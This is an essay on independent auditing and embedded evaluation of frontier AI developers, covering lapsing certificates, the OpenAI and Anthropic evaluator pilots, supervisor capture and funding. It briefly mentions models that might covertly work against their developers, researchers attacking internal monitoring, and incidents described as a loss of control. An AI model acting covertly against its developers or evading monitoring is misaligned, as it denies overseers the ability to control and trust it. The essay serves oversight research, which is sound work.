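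Reviewers would soon run out of time if they investigated every incident in depth. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The outside investigation of that attack took three people six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days, not counting the write-up. Eighty such investigations would take 1,440 person-days, more than six years of one person's work. Reviewers would have to investigate the worst incidents fully and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, a company might label a serious incident as minor to avoid a review.

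### Certificates that lapse

An ordinary certificate expires on a fixed date. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, each finding would also state the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when a key one no longer held. Take a certificate stating that the 200-billion-parameter example model can't break into a defended network without human help. Its conditions might be:

- the hash of the weights that the auditor tested
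- a list of the tools the model can use
- a limit of 100,000 reasoning tokens per task
- monitoring of every agent that runs on the model inside the company

If the developer gave the model a web browser in March, the certificate would lapse then, even if its printed expiry date was in August. The model might still be unable to break into the network, but nobody would vouch for that until it was tested again. For this to be useful, customers and regulators would need a public page showing which certificates were still valid.

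Nobody has settled which changes are big enough to count. The EU's Code gives examples, including new tools and more inference compute, but doesn't specify how much more. California requires new risk results for a "substantially modified" model. The EU does set a numerical threshold of one-third of training compute, but uses it to determine who is legally responsible for a modified model, and a much smaller change can add dangerous capabilities.

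A numerical threshold for each change would be easy to evade, even by accident. If a rule ignored any increase in the reasoning-token limit below 25%, four successive increases of 20% would double the limit (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) without triggering a review. The rule should therefore measure every change from the version the auditor last tested.

A rule can also be too sensitive. A developer that makes 20 small changes a week makes 1,040 a year. If the rule wrongly treated 2% of them as important, the certificate would lapse about 21 times a year, and customers would learn to ignore it. A short set of tests after each change would help, but it could miss small or unexpected effects. The developer is the first to know about a change, so it will probably have to make the initial decision about whether the change is important. An auditor could then check a sample of the changes that the developer had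 called unimportant.

### The September commitments and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day and later drew criticism over its most specific promise, "employee-like access".

At the end of September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, President Trump's text encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Either would seem to satisfy that wording, but an auditor would normally check a company's claims against a standard, while an evaluator might run one narrow set of tests. CNBC also reports that it is still unclear who will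 fund these outsiders, how much access they will have and who they will report to.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to act, giving six METR employees access to its offices and systems in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. The company also withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter.

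Anthropic's other partnerships are at an earlier stage. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Early coverage placed SecureBio in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, but Anthropic later removed that statement from its post, according to Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès de niveau*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

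A team of six can't read everything that a company of Anthropic's size produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the team will spend most of its time just keeping up. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities, which seems sensible. Until that happens, the team's silence on a topic may mean that it hasn't looked into it.

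### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task and different terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
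| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

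This is less than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

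Assessors' limited access to employees is another weak point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI must pre-approve any employees with whom Apollo Research has substantive conversations. According to Reuters, METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

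Evaluators may also find it hard to publish what employees tell them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which bar Apollo Research from using information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. Apollo Research can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

The timing made these limits look worse. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them suggested, in comments published by CNBC, that they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

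Still, OpenAI's pilots improve on some earlier arrangements. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but insists that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge, which seems fair. The most serious restriction is probably the ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models, because those models may pose risks long before the public can use them.

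OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing their findings. This is one of seven principles the company set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a finding about poor management. Any delay should have a fixed limit.

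### The case for dedicated supervisors

Governments already supervise some companies continuously. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures. Supervisors can also question staff, attend meetings and ask for almost any document. They look mainly at whether the bank manages its own risks well, and examine the underlying data when something seems wrong. Government inspectors also have permanent offices at US nuclear power plants.

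Peter Wills argued in a 2025 paper that frontier AI needs supervision of this kind, partly because it is hard for companies to prepare for supervisors who have permanent access. Supervisors who follow one company for years also learn how its systems and managers work, and can notice problems that begin and end between scheduled audits. This supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could do great damage and there are few companies to supervise. Perhaps half a dozen US companies work at the frontier of AI.

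Supervision would be a small expense for frontier developers. Placing 20 supervisors at each of five developers would require 100 people. At $400,000 per supervisor a year, including overheads, the total would be $40 million, or $8 million per developer. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, that is 0.04% of revenue. Bank regulators commonly recover such costs through fees, and an AI supervisor could do the same.

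Regulatory capture is a more serious objection. A regulator is captured when it puts the industry's interests ahead of the public's, because its staff hope for jobs there or come to share the industry's outlook. Close daily contact makes this more likely. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the regulator had inspectors on site. The regulator's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner the expense.

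Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. He would also have them examine one topic at several companies at once, so that an unusually lenient judgement stands out. Embedded evaluators need similar rules, since their daily contact with the company is just as close and they have no legal power over it.

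The lack of an agreed risk measure for frontier models also weakens the comparison with banking and nuclear power. Bank supervisors can use agreed measures of possible losses, and nuclear inspectors can use estimates of how likely a reactor core is to be damaged. An AI supervisor would have to rely more on personal judgement, which leaves more room for capture and honest mistakes. Anthropic, which compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, concedes that the parallel is imperfect. However, the lack of agreed measures is also a reason to have people on site who can follow up on something unexpected, since nobody yet knows which questions a standard form should include.

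### Are there enough people?

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier models but few people to use them. In May, three months before enforcement began, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small. It cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It also warned that a planned change to the law would give the office more to supervise, including some AI systems built by the companies that make the underlying models.

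Outside evaluators are also short of staff. METR has six employees at Anthropic, Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI, and the same few organisations test models before release and investigate incidents. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Training enough experts will take longer, and AI companies compete to hire them.

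Most countries have even less capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries with less capacity will probably depend on work done in the United States, Britain and the EU, which makes it more important that evaluators there publish enough for others to use.

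### Who should pay?

In most industries the audited company pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Yet Anthropic lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough that the fees may matter little to it, but losing the joint business could matter more. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

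Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment from the company it is assessing, though OpenAI will provide compute, equipment and workspace for its pilot. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on donors and on developers continuing to give them access.

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories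 reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a frontier model. Even so, all three changes would be possible in AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could assign the auditors and re-check a sample of their work. Public funding would also mean that auditors don't depend on the audited company for payment, but it would expose their work to budget cuts and political pressure.

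Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that would do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in this market. But the safeguards they propose would also constrain their employers.

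Two California bills from 2025, as introduced, took different approaches. AB 1405 would have the state keep a register of AI auditors and accept reports of their misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify auditors and check for complaints, though it wouldn't establish their competence. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but they could favor whichever body had the easiest standards unless the state was willing to withdraw that body's approval.

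### Does routine monitoring become paperwork?

Critics of regular audits fear that companies will learn to produce the right documents without becoming any safer. Supporters share some of this concern. Christoph warns that the EU's rules could generate paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no useful information, and Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing becoming "a checkbox exercise". *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that reviews cost money and create security risks, because more people see confidential information.

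The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on what the monitors do. A METR employee found new vulnerabilities by attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same with OpenAI's. They would have found none of these vulnerabilities by using a form to check whether the monitoring existed. These were first attempts, so later rounds may find less, either because the systems have improved or because the attackers have run out of ideas.

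Banking offers evidence from a longer period. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere, which get less of supervisors' time. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and were less volatile, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Some hidden difference between the matched banks might explain part of the result, but it is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk.

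Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. A supervisor or auditor of AI companies could guard against this by publishing how many of the problems it reported have been fixed, how long each fix took, and whether a new test confirmed it.
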